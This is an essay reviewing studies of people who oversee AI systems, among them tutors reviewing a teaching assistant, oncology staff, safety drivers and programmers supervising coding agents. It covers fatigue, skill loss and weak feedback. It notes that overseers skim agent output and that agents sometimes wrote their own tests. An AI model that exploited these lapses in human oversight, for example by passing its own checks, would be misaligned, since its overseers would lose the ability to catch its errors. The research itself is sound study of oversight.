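In Ma's example, an AI system recommends declining a mortgage application, but a bank employee knows something about the applicant that isn't in the data. In a real bank, the freedom to decide might motivate her even though she would learn little, and slowly, from overruling the AI. She may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan she approved, and she never finds out whether an applicant she declined would have repaid.

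*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024) comes closer to oversight because its 102 participants trained for a quality control task and later had to cope when the AI failed. During training, the AI either made the decisions (full automation) or assisted trainees who made the decisions themselves (partial automation). Full automation reduced trainees' sense of autonomy, their engagement with the task, how much skill they acquired and their self-determined motivation, meaning motivation from interest or personal values rather than pressure. Trainees with partial automation adapted better when the AI failed.

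Partial automation was better for the trainees and also prepared them better to step in. This supports the idea that harm to the overseer weakens the safeguard, but it doesn't prove that motivation made the difference. Trainees with partial automation practiced making decisions, and practice builds skill even in people who dislike it. One could predict the same result from Bainbridge's argument about automation without considering motivation.

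Partial automation also has a drawback, because highly automated systems improve performance when they work correctly. A factory that lets trainees decide may therefore have to accept more mistakes while they learn. Practicing on old cases would avoid this, but trainees might care less about decisions that change nothing.

People also don't always use their freedom well. *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?* describes an online experiment in which participants made predictions with an AI's advice. Those who had full control over how much weight to give the advice tended to stay close to the initial weight. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also had the final say, and they reversed many correct recommendations. Early freedom may therefore help people learn but still lead to worse decisions, particularly when the AI is more accurate than they are.

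### Workers whom the AI watches

Nikolova's Dutch experiment is about workers whom AI monitors rather than people who oversee AI, even though its title includes "human oversight".

In October and November 2025, respondents read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory and rated the job. They then read that the factory was introducing a system to detect hazards such as faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Nikolova randomly varied whether trained human supervisors, AI, or both did the monitoring and made recommendations, such as taking a break. Respondents then rated the job again. The table shows the effects compared with human supervisors alone, in standard deviations.

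| Rating | AI only | AI and human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness of the safety system | −0.08 | 0.03 |

The effects on the job itself are small. A fall of 0.15 standard deviations in job satisfaction is roughly 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. The effects on dignity and privacy are about three to four times as large, while neither difference in effectiveness is statistically significant. Respondents evidently thought the AI would work but disliked the idea of it watching people. When Nikolova excluded respondents who had rushed or misunderstood the scenario, the effects on job satisfaction became slightly larger.

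Nikolova had expected human supervisors to soften the effects of AI monitoring, but adding them made almost no difference. Appointing human overseers may therefore do little to reassure workers. It might still reassure them if they knew that the supervisor could overrule the AI, or if they had met the supervisor.

The supervisor who works alongside the AI is the person in this scenario most like an overseer, but respondents did not rate her job. She might enjoy having a system that spots hazards she would miss. She might also spend less time talking to workers and more time checking alerts. The same system could improve her job while making the assembly-line worker's job worse, so researchers can't use ratings of one job to judge the other.

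### Months on the job and real consequences

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. If people who approve an AI's work are less satisfied than people who share the work, it isn't because people who were already unhappier chose to be approvers. But the experiments mostly measure first impressions. Hosanagar and Ahn's students used AI in a single 105-minute session, and Nikolova's respondents only imagined the factory.

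Over several months, the effects could grow or fade. Boredom might build up once the novelty of the AI wears off, or people might get used to having less control and look for meaning elsewhere in the job. Some people who dislike the work would quit, which would raise the average satisfaction of the group even if nobody had come to like the work more. An employer who surveyed only current overseers could then wrongly conclude that people had adapted.

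Real stakes could also change the results in either direction. Hosanagar and Ahn's students got the same course credit whichever arrangement they worked under. A clinical safety officer could face an investigation for missing an error, which would make her job more stressful than theirs. But she could also prevent a serious injury, which might make hours of checking feel more worthwhile than approving a short story.

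These experiments also leave out long periods of watching a reliable system without knowing what one has missed, which work psychology suggests is the hardest part of the job. To study this, researchers could randomly assign overseers to different versions of their role for six months, plant errors in the AI's output, and regularly ask the overseers about their motivation and satisfaction. They could then see whether the overseers who became less motivated also caught fewer errors.

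Such a trial would need about 1,400 overseers in two equal groups if the true difference in job satisfaction were 0.15 standard deviations, as in Nikolova's experiment. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that each group needs about 16 ÷ d² participants, where d is the difference to be detected in standard deviations. With only 102 people, the number in the quality control experiment, split evenly between the groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Surveying each overseer several times would reduce the number needed, but few employers have enough overseers to run the trial alone.

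## Field studies of tutors and clinicians who oversee AI

Researchers who have followed overseers through months of real work have studied far fewer people than such a trial would need. They haven't randomly assigned anyone to a role, and they have relied mostly on what overseers told them. But their participants had time to get bored, lose skills and form a settled view of the job.

### A semester of reviewing an AI learning assistant

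For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. All were advanced students in computer science or related fields, and half had tutored before. They taught a weekly class, graded exercises and oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used to work through problems. They had to complete at least five reviews a week, in which they read anonymized conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

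One of the researchers sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings and took notes without joining in. The tutors attended a one-hour workshop after six weeks and another after twelve, where they wrote down their experiences and then worked in groups of four to sort them. They also filled in four questionnaires based on the SMART model during the semester. None of the researchers helped run the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

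Six tutors said in the first workshop that the task was repetitive, and all eight did in the second. They called it tiring, boring and tedious. People in earlier design workshops run by Faas and colleagues had described rechecking straightforward AI output in much the same way. One tutor, though, said that giving feedback on the assistant's misbehavior was "a dopamine hit," and others enjoyed learning how the assistant answered questions. Another found the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons," because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors mentioned oversight less and less in their weekly meetings as the semester went on.

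Despite these complaints, the tutors rated oversight in the questionnaire as about as stimulating as the rest of their job. The wording of the questions may explain this. The tutors had to say whether the task required a lot of thinking, a variety of skills, and solving problems with no obvious correct answer. Some of the apparent stimulation may have been confusion, because a tutor who was bored by long conversations and had no idea what a good answer looked like could truthfully agree that there was no obvious correct answer.

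The tutors felt less mastery in overseeing the assistant than in teaching. Only one of them felt more mastery in week 9 than in week 5, although mastery usually grows with practice. In the first workshop, seven of the eight wondered whether their comments had any effect.

The tutors were right to wonder, because nothing they wrote changed the assistant until week 9. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them influence what students saw. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had almost no causal power for two months, so their apparent motivation problem was partly an accurate view of the job.

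The tutors' ratings for autonomy stayed high. One tutor reported using this freedom to choose "what goal to pursue," but in the second workshop asked for more guidance "so that we are all on the same page." Another had noticed that they treated something as a problem in one conversation and wanted the opposite in the next. Some of the autonomy the tutors reported may have existed only because nobody had told them what the assistant was supposed to do.

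The tutors also found the workload tolerable, although several disliked reading long conversations to the end. Their ratings of its tolerability fell somewhat over the semester, possibly because their own courses became more demanding. Relatedness differed most between oversight and the rest of the job, but the tutors said little about it at first. They met students in class every week, so they may not have needed contact through the oversight task.

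### Six changes in week 9

After the first workshop, Faas and colleagues designed six changes to address these problems, and introduced them all in week 9.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued the control it gave them |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for all the tutors to see | They valued the sense of community, and some wanted to include students |
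| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on the quality of their feedback | One valued it but wanted comments more often and in real time |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They discussed it little, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who couldn't reply | Some used it to correct specific mistakes, but it did little to connect them with students |
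| Change to the assistant | Revised the assistant's standing instructions to reflect the tutors' comments | They became clearer about the purpose of the task but wanted continuous changes |

The revised instructions told the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. This was the only time the tutors' comments changed the assistant.

Mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors between the two workshops and stayed the same for the other. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the tutors felt more able to spot bad answers. The mastery questions asked whether they had clear goals, whether the task showed them how well they were doing, and whether they got feedback from their team. A feedback inbox would raise ratings on the last question almost automatically. In the second workshop, all eight tutors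 still raised doubts about the impact of their work. One tutor had noticed the change to the assistant, but the tutors couldn't see their later comments leading to better answers.

The tutors praised peer sharing, but seven of the eight then gave the oversight task the same rating for relatedness as before, or a lower one. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made them notice how little contact the task provided. The feature may also have added little, since the tutors already met every week and had been privately passing around anonymized conversations. In addition, one of the two questions about relatedness was about whether the results of the task significantly affected other people's lives, which sharing an amusing conversation with a colleague wouldn't change.

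Students remained anonymous, which protected their privacy but kept the tutors at a distance. Faas and colleagues point out that users' privacy can conflict with making oversight more personal, because more personal oversight reveals more about the people who use the AI system.

The filter seems to have made the work more interesting for some tutors, since ratings for stimulation became more spread out after week 9. But letting overseers choose what to read could weaken the oversight. If the assistant made most of its mistakes in short, dull conversations, tutors who filtered out those conversations would enjoy the job more and catch fewer errors. Faas and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors the tutors caught, which would have been hard because nobody had settled what counted as an error.

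With only eight tutors and no control group, the study can't establish how much the changes helped. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. Because all six changes were introduced together, it is unclear which of them raised the mastery ratings. But practice alone probably doesn't explain the increase, since the tutors had already been practicing for weeks without feeling more competent.

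### What a better interface can't provide

Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can make oversight more stimulating and connect overseers with each other. They also conclude that it can't make up for the lack of a visible link between what overseers do and what happens as a result, which they consider a problem with oversight itself.

A tutor's comment matters only if someone accepts it, the assistant changes, and students get better answers. For the tutor to know that it mattered, someone also has to tell her or let her see the difference. These are mostly decisions for the people who run the course, and the university could have redesigned the comment box without making any of them.

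The lecturer still had good reason to be cautious. The tutors contradicted each other and sometimes themselves, so feeding every comment straight into the assistant might have made it worse. A visible link between comments and results would have helped the tutors' motivation, but it could have exposed students to untested changes. One compromise would be to test changes first and tell the tutors which of their comments had led to them.

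A related problem is that tutors have no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. An interface can show them where they disagree, but someone has to decide, for example, how much of a solution the assistant should give away. Faas and colleagues argue that if nobody takes responsibility for this decision, it falls to whichever tutor happens to be reading the conversation. More training in how the AI works wouldn't settle the question, because it is about what good teaching is.

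They are also wary of making oversight rewarding by making it educational. Some tutors found the task worthwhile because they learned from the assistant's answers. But a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may become worse at recognizing a bad one.

### A year of AI in radiation oncology

Something similar seems to have happened to experienced staff in a hospital system with five sites in North America. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed them through the first 12 months of routine work with an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer. A good plan gives the tumor a high dose and spares the healthy tissue around it. Usually a specialist called a dosimetrist designs the plan, a physicist is responsible for the machines, and a radiation oncologist guides the patient's care. With the AI system,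 the clinicians reviewed and adjusted a first plan that it produced, so they were in the loop and were users of the system as much as overseers.

Ehsan and colleagues conducted 24 interviews, held five workshops and, in 52 sessions, observed people thinking aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight hospital administrators.

In the first months after a hospital introduced an AI planning system, planning was 15 percent faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. But some had begun to check less. One dosimetrist, who used to work out three or four possible plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. An oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." A physicist noticed that all the AI's suggestions were starting to look right to him, even when they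 weren't perfect. The hospital's figures didn't show these changes because plan quality stayed within acceptable limits.

After about six months, the worries became more specific. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They did, but it took longer than it used to.

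Some people also lost confidence in their own judgment. One physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. This is compatible with the higher confidence that staff reported at first, because a person can feel surer that a plan is good but less sure that she could have judged it alone. A survey question about "confidence" could easily fail to distinguish the two kinds of confidence.

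Concerns about professional identity came last, although Ehsan and colleagues don't tie them to a particular month. Early on, staff called the system a "teammate" or an "assistant." Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers." They mostly expected to keep their jobs but feared that the jobs would mean less to them. Some also worried that managers would see them as expensive supervisors for the AI, though managers did not treat them that way during the study. These fears were largely about what the job might become rather than what it already was.

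The effects also varied with experience and the case. In routine cases, even skeptics thought it reasonable to trust the AI and move faster. A senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, whereas less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much in complex cases. A few people tried to keep their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist organized a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed the AI's output before running it, with a free coffee for the closest guess.

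It is uncertain how much skill the staff lost, because Ehsan and colleagues report no before-and-after timings, had no comparison hospital, and relied heavily on people's memories of how good they used to be. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites some support from another field, an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues that documented a loss of skill in endoscopists after exposure to AI. Staff could also become slower at making plans without becoming worse at judging them. Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether staff let more bad plans through, which is what matters most for patients.

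After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display that showed clinicians, but not managers, who had done what with earlier plans, when and why. It included information unavailable to the AI, such as a foreign patient's visa limiting how long treatment could last. Clinicians said the display helped them decide when to rely on the AI. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues fix the AI's mistakes, partly because this reassured him that he was still needed. An oncologist said that in one month his team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed, and the team used such records to prevent a staff cut.

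This display gave the clinicians regular evidence that people were catching errors, which the tutors never had. It seems to have helped their sense of purpose more than their skills. Clinicians were already reviewing its records in the month-six workshop, but dosimetrists still reported a loss of skill in month nine. Seeing a colleague correct a plan may be reassuring and even instructive, but it is a poor substitute for the practice of making plans.

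The records also show how an overseer's interests can affect the evidence about oversight. Staff who need to prove they are necessary have a reason to document every mistake the AI makes. That may make them more watchful, but it could also encourage them to override plans that are good enough.

### Drivers who watch self-driving cars

Safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars on public roads and take over when necessary, are closer to full-time overseers than the tutors and clinicians, who had other work to do. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China in 2022. Between them, the drivers had worked for eight companies, and each had from six months to five and a half years of experience in the job.

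Nearly all the drivers, 24 of the 26, said they had to pay much more attention when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. Few had noticed their attention slipping, and some said they became more attentive the longer a drive went on. The vigilance experiments would suggest the opposite. But the drivers usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, in busy city traffic, with cars that made mistakes. They would also be in any crash they failed to prevent. Staying alert still took effort, and one driver said he was very tired by the end of the day.

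The drivers may also have overstated how alert they were. Eight said their companies would punish or even fire them for accidents, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have wanted to admit to lapses.

Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied eight operators who rode on automated shuttles. Over two months, the operators reported marked sleepiness on only 1 percent of shifts and seldom felt stressed, although they had slept less than six hours before 27 percent of shifts. In a separate experiment, the researchers recorded the operators' gaze on complex stretches of road. When the operators should have looked left, they failed to do so 21 percent of the time. The figure was 38 percent for looking right and 58 percent for looking behind the vehicle.

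These operators seem to have been fairly comfortable in their work but missed a lot of what was around them. An employer who asked only about stress and tiredness would have found little to worry about. The figures don't show that automation caused the missed glances, because drivers of ordinary buses may not look everywhere they should either.

The safety drivers' satisfaction often depended on what happened after they reported a fault. One felt satisfied when engineers fixed a problem within days, because he had helped to improve the car. Another reported the same fault at the same intersection several times, and when nothing changed, he concluded that the company didn't want to give him much attention. The engineers may have been working on the fault, but he had no way of knowing.

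The drivers had less control over their methods than the tutors did. Some companies told them to take over at the first sign of trouble, while others wanted them to wait so engineers could see what the car did wrong. Drivers usually followed these rules in ordinary traffic and ignored them in emergencies. In risky situations, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control even if the car might be making the right decision.

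A driver learns more about the car's limits by waiting to see whether it copes, but taking over early is safer. The drivers said they learned best from this trial and error, and one needed about a year to get to know the car well. Software updates then made some of that knowledge outdated, and engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what had changed.

For many of the drivers, it was still a good job. They had a stable salary, and one said his insurance and housing benefits were much better than he would get driving for a ride-hailing app. They could be satisfied with the job overall while feeling ignored in their oversight work.

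The occupation has changed since those interviews. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. By March 2026, passengers in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride with no safety driver on board. People who watch these cars from an office do not face the physical danger that helped keep the Chinese drivers alert.

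Some evidence comes from people who drive vehicles from an office, though it applies only loosely. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 remote drivers and interviewed four for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* Eleven of the 16 found remote driving more stressful than being a safety driver in the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. Even so, the drivers interviewed said they never felt disengaged. Drivers also described a strong sense of community and felt that their work with engineers influenced the system's design. But they were steering the vehicles themselves, which gave them plenty to do. A remote assistant who waits until a car needs help might feel very differently.

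### Is autonomy the weak point?

People often assume that overseeing AI is unpleasant mainly because it takes away control. These studies give only partial support to that view.

| Overseers | Control over the work | Evidence that their work made a difference | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | High | None until week 9, then one change | Repetition and unclear impact |
| Oncology staff | Could adjust the AI's plans | More after the display showed colleagues' corrections | Fading skills and a less meaningful role |
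| Safety drivers | Limited by company rules | Depended on whether engineers fixed reported faults | Fatigue, risk and neglected reports |

The tutors had a lot of autonomy and still found the work tedious, so autonomy is not enough to make oversight satisfying. The safety drivers had less autonomy, but some enjoyed seeing the car improve because of their reports. If lack of control were the main problem, we would expect the tutors to have been more satisfied than the drivers. The comparison is loose, since the drivers had chosen a job in self-driving cars and many were enthusiastic about the technology, while the tutors had signed up to teach.

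Ehsan and colleagues list reduced autonomy among the harms they found in oncology. But the clinicians they describe were free to disagree with the AI and had become less willing to do so, which is closer to a loss of self-efficacy. More formal authority would probably not help these clinicians much, because they weren't fully using the authority they already had. Practice without the AI seems more likely to restore their willingness to disagree.

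Content moderation, in which people review online posts all day, is the best counterexample. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes it as highly repetitive, demanding work with little autonomy, and identifies a perceived lack of influence and autonomy as a key cause of stress. The tutors' task was also repetitive, but they had to review only five conversations a week. If the university had given them hundreds a day in a fixed order, they would probably have complained about autonomy too. People tend to talk about what they lack, so a study of overseers who have plenty of freedom can't show that freedom is unimportant.

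For overseers who control their own pace, poor feedback seems to be a more serious problem than lack of autonomy. Their sense of purpose also seems to depend partly on feedback, since the tutors could explain the point of their task more clearly after they had seen the assistant change. Lack of autonomy could be just as harmful for people who monitor a live system or work through a queue, but these studies provide little evidence about them.

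People can also lose their sense of purpose in different ways. The tutors doubted that the oversight task was worth doing. The oncology staff had no doubt that treating cancer was worthwhile, but some were no longer sure that their own expertise made a difference. Reminding them that patients' lives were at stake would not have addressed that concern. The record of 23 dose violations was more useful because it showed what would have gone wrong without the staff.

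## Interviews and company records on programmers who supervise AI agents

Some programmers who supervise AI agents enjoy the work, but others feel they have lost the part of programming they liked most. Programmers should suffer less from poor feedback than the tutors did, because they can run an agent's code and see whether it works. Many can also choose which tasks to hand over. Their dissatisfaction therefore suggests that missing feedback and too little freedom are not the only things that make oversight unpleasant.

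### From writing code to assigning it

A programmer working without AI may spend most of a day on one problem, reading the existing code, writing a change, running it and finding out why it fails. With an agent, she describes the change she wants, and the agent edits the files and runs the commands. Meanwhile she can start another agent on something else. She comes back to answer the agents' questions, grant permissions, read their work and send back whatever is wrong.

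This can take up much of the week. Anthropic puts average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week. Anthropic (2025) compared its staff's sessions from February and August 2025. The agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, while the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Each agent needed less attention, so the programmer could run more of them.

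Most of these programmers both use and oversee the agents, so they face the conflict of interest that Mitchell and colleagues describe, along with the risk of approval fatigue.

### Control and mastery among experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells coding agents. The developers described four kinds of oversight.

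| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed things the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions | Agents went off on tangents, and developers knew little about how they worked |
| Joint planning | Agreed a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves | Developers couldn't tell beforehand how much detail an agent would need |
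| Live monitoring | Seldom did more than glance at the agent's log | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to put right midway |
| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests, sent work back | The code was unfamiliar, and each revision needed a new review |

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward and rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small, quick tasks, which left little to watch. The developers had mostly avoided the long monitoring that wears down people who watch camera feeds.

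Nobody seems to have told the programmers how to check the agents' work, so they had a good deal of method autonomy. Yet several felt they had little control over what an agent did. One had to ask another team to install the agent and thought that team had probably chosen the model too. The same programmer found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Being able to stop an agent gives an overseer some causal power, but not precise control over what the agent does.

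Part of this problem may be a lack of practice. Most of the developers steered their agents through individual requests, while more experienced ones argued that standing instructions, which the agent reads before every task, directly affected quality. A developer who learned to write such instructions might feel more in control even if neither the agent nor her formal authority changed.

Mastery also suffered. One developer's understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level," and even changing a font size took this person quite a while. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Some developers responded by checking more. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

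Others assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, but the shortcuts fail in predictable places. A test catches only the kind of fault its writer thought of, and sometimes an agent had written the tests as well.

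One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit," but admitted to being no judge of Go. Shipping a working feature in a new language probably raises a programmer's self-efficacy, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice a subtle fault in code written in that language.

In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interpretation, the "craftsman" model of programming is giving way to a "developer-manager" for whom writing code is secondary. They asked how people oversaw agents, but they didn't ask how satisfied those people were or count missed errors.

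### Anthropic's staff in 2025

In a 2025 study, Anthropic asked its staff more directly how they felt. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August and interviewed the first 53 who responded. Anthropic sells the agents its staff were describing, and the answers were not anonymous, so employees had some reason to sound enthusiastic, which makes their complaints more convincing than their praise.

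The interviewees disagreed about whether they missed writing code. "It's the end of an era for me," said one who had programmed for 25 years and drew much of their professional satisfaction from being good at it. Another said, "Spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling." A third missed being absorbed in reworking code but would gladly give that up for the extra productivity. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited instead, after realizing that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code."

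Anthropic concludes that the difference depends on which parts of the work people find meaningful. It doesn't report how many people were on each side, and people with strong feelings either way were probably more likely to volunteer.

At that time, staff could still keep much of the work they enjoyed. On average, they estimated that 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. They also kept most of the high-level design. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's knowledge workers had wanted a similar arrangement.

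About half of them reported no change in how they worked with colleagues, but others now took most of their questions to Claude. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but conceded that they learned faster this way. People who move into managing agents may lose the pleasure that managers get from helping junior colleagues.

Some interviewees worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", which is Bainbridge's irony applied to programming with AI. Checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people may lose by letting Claude write it. One engineer worried less about losing the skill itself than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Another admitted to getting worse at programming but wasn't bothered, since the skills could come back if needed. But people would have to notice that they need them, and a reviewer who has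 forgotten what a certain kind of fault looks like may not realize that anything is missing.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

A year later, Anthropic's programmers had far more to supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes the evidence for that study, which came from personnel files, records of agent use, calendars, internal messages, interview scorecards and 17 employee interviews.

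Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions spent 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. The figure doesn't show whether that person was busy with other agents, in a meeting or at lunch.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights an estimate of how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. It was 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9 percent of the text. Someone has to decide which parts to read, though much of it is presumably not worth reading.

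This is hard to reconcile with one interviewee's expectation in 2025 that engineers would take accountability for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes." An engineer who can't know what 100 agents did lacks epistemic access and could easily become a moral crumple zone, even with a good salary and complete freedom over how to work.

Programmers should, in principle, have more timing autonomy than someone watching a robotaxi, because an agent that has stopped to ask a question does no damage while it waits. But the requests don't come sorted by importance. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, a software engineer, also notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, managers could relieve some of the strain by telling programmers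 to let the agents wait.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work," such as writing specifications for groups of agents, monitoring their progress and setting some agents to review others. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent between fall 2025 and spring 2026. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions, which vary in length. Meta-work is also broader than oversight, although writing instructions that limit what an agent may do is oversight in Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode.

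Some of this work may be quite interesting. One of Hochstein's examples is an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and someone had to design it. A programmer who misses solving problems could find new ones in that kind of design, but not in answering juice-box questions.

In a staff survey from April 2026, 20 percent said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the research. Only 27 percent said that Claude had made them more productive, which is strangely low given that staff in the 2025 survey estimated an average gain of 50 percent. Perhaps people described the changes in their own words and mentioned only what came to mind. If so, probably more than 20 percent had noticed a change of role. The figure also doesn't show whether they liked the new role.

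Employees seem to have had less choice than before about when to use AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and "use Claude for everything." An engineer under that pressure can't easily keep the exciting tasks for herself, as a colleague did in 2025. Her job could then become less satisfying even if the agents improved.

There is less evidence on safety. Dominguez reports that engineers removed or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. This is mildly encouraging, but people reverse code only when they notice a fault, so a team that had stopped reading carefully could have a low rate because it missed faults.

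Anthropic also had a commercial interest in these results, which it published in the run-up to its stock market listing. Bot Mutiny describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the research. The counts of sessions and hours are probably accurate because they come from records, but the choice of what to count is harder to trust. Nobody counted missed errors or measured job satisfaction in a way that would let readers compare 2026 with 2025.

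### Students who lost and regained their judgment

People at the start of their careers gave a bleaker account. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 43 students on a third-year software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Software architecture is the overall design of a program and how its parts fit together. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times, then held four focus groups with eight of the 16 teams.

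Almost all the students began the course confident in their programming. Some were excited to learn a language that employers wanted, or to finally be allowed to use AI in a course. They then had to use tools that many had never used before, with two weeks to design the system and two to build it. One student called AI "the only glue" that let the class make progress.

Some students let AI set up the program and make many of the design decisions, while believing they had made those decisions themselves. They accepted code they couldn't follow, and when it broke, they couldn't repair it, so they asked AI again. When the moderator of one group asked what they did with answers they couldn't check, one student said they would "try to keep going," another said, "Cross your fingers," and four more nodded.

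These students could run their code whenever they liked, but one described fixing an error, getting a new one, and not knowing whether the program was closer to working or further away. An error message is useful feedback only to someone who knows enough to interpret it. The advantage programmers have over the tutors therefore depends on expertise, which these students didn't yet have.

The students described shame at having to rely on AI, frustration at being stuck, and a growing distance from work that had begun to feel pointless. Cassee and colleagues interpret this through self-determination theory. Deadlines the students couldn't control weakened their autonomy, and working next to an AI that seemed to know more than they did weakened their sense of competence. Once they stopped caring, they had even less reason to learn what they needed to know to take back control.

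Others kept their judgment throughout the project or regained it along the way. They all knew the technology, either from the start or because they learned it once they saw that they lacked that knowledge. They also changed how they worked, having AI take small steps that they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to explain what it had written. One compared AI to milk in tea: "A little bit would enhance the drink, but too much could ruin it."

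Halfway through the project, the teachers gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. The second half also allowed three weeks for building instead of two, and one week for design instead of two. Students' accounts suggest that the training and the extra building time both helped, but it's difficult to say how much because there was no comparison class. The teams also spent most of their effort in the second half reworking a program they already had, and anyone is likely to understand a program better the second time around.

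Cassee and colleagues can't say how many students surrendered their judgment, and several students described both surrendering and applying it. One researcher coded all the transcripts, as is normal for this kind of interpretive study. The researchers also left out teams with serious internal conflicts, which may have hidden some of the worst experiences. In a side finding relevant to employers, the multiple-choice survey questions didn't detect the surrender of judgment, which emerged only when students wrote or talked about it in their own words.

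### Promotion or loss of craft

Supervising agents can be seen optimistically as a promotion, since the programmer decides what to build, assigns the work and judges the results, much as a senior engineer does with a team. Some of Anthropic's interviewees compared the shift to earlier changes in programming. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and few who no longer have to do so feel their work has lost its meaning.

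One weakness of the comparison is that an agent's code has to be checked by someone who understands it. Programmers can use a modern language without understanding how it handles memory because the tools that translate it almost never make mistakes, so nobody has to check their output. The comparison will fit better as agents improve, but supervisors will then have the familiar problem of watching for rare errors.

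On the pessimistic reading, the programmer has lost the craft of making things and getting better at it, and now inspects what an AI agent has made. In the job characteristics model, her work has less task identity and perhaps less skill variety. This describes the 25-year veteran well but not the engineer who was excited to get more done, and it would be condescending to tell that engineer that they had failed to notice a loss.

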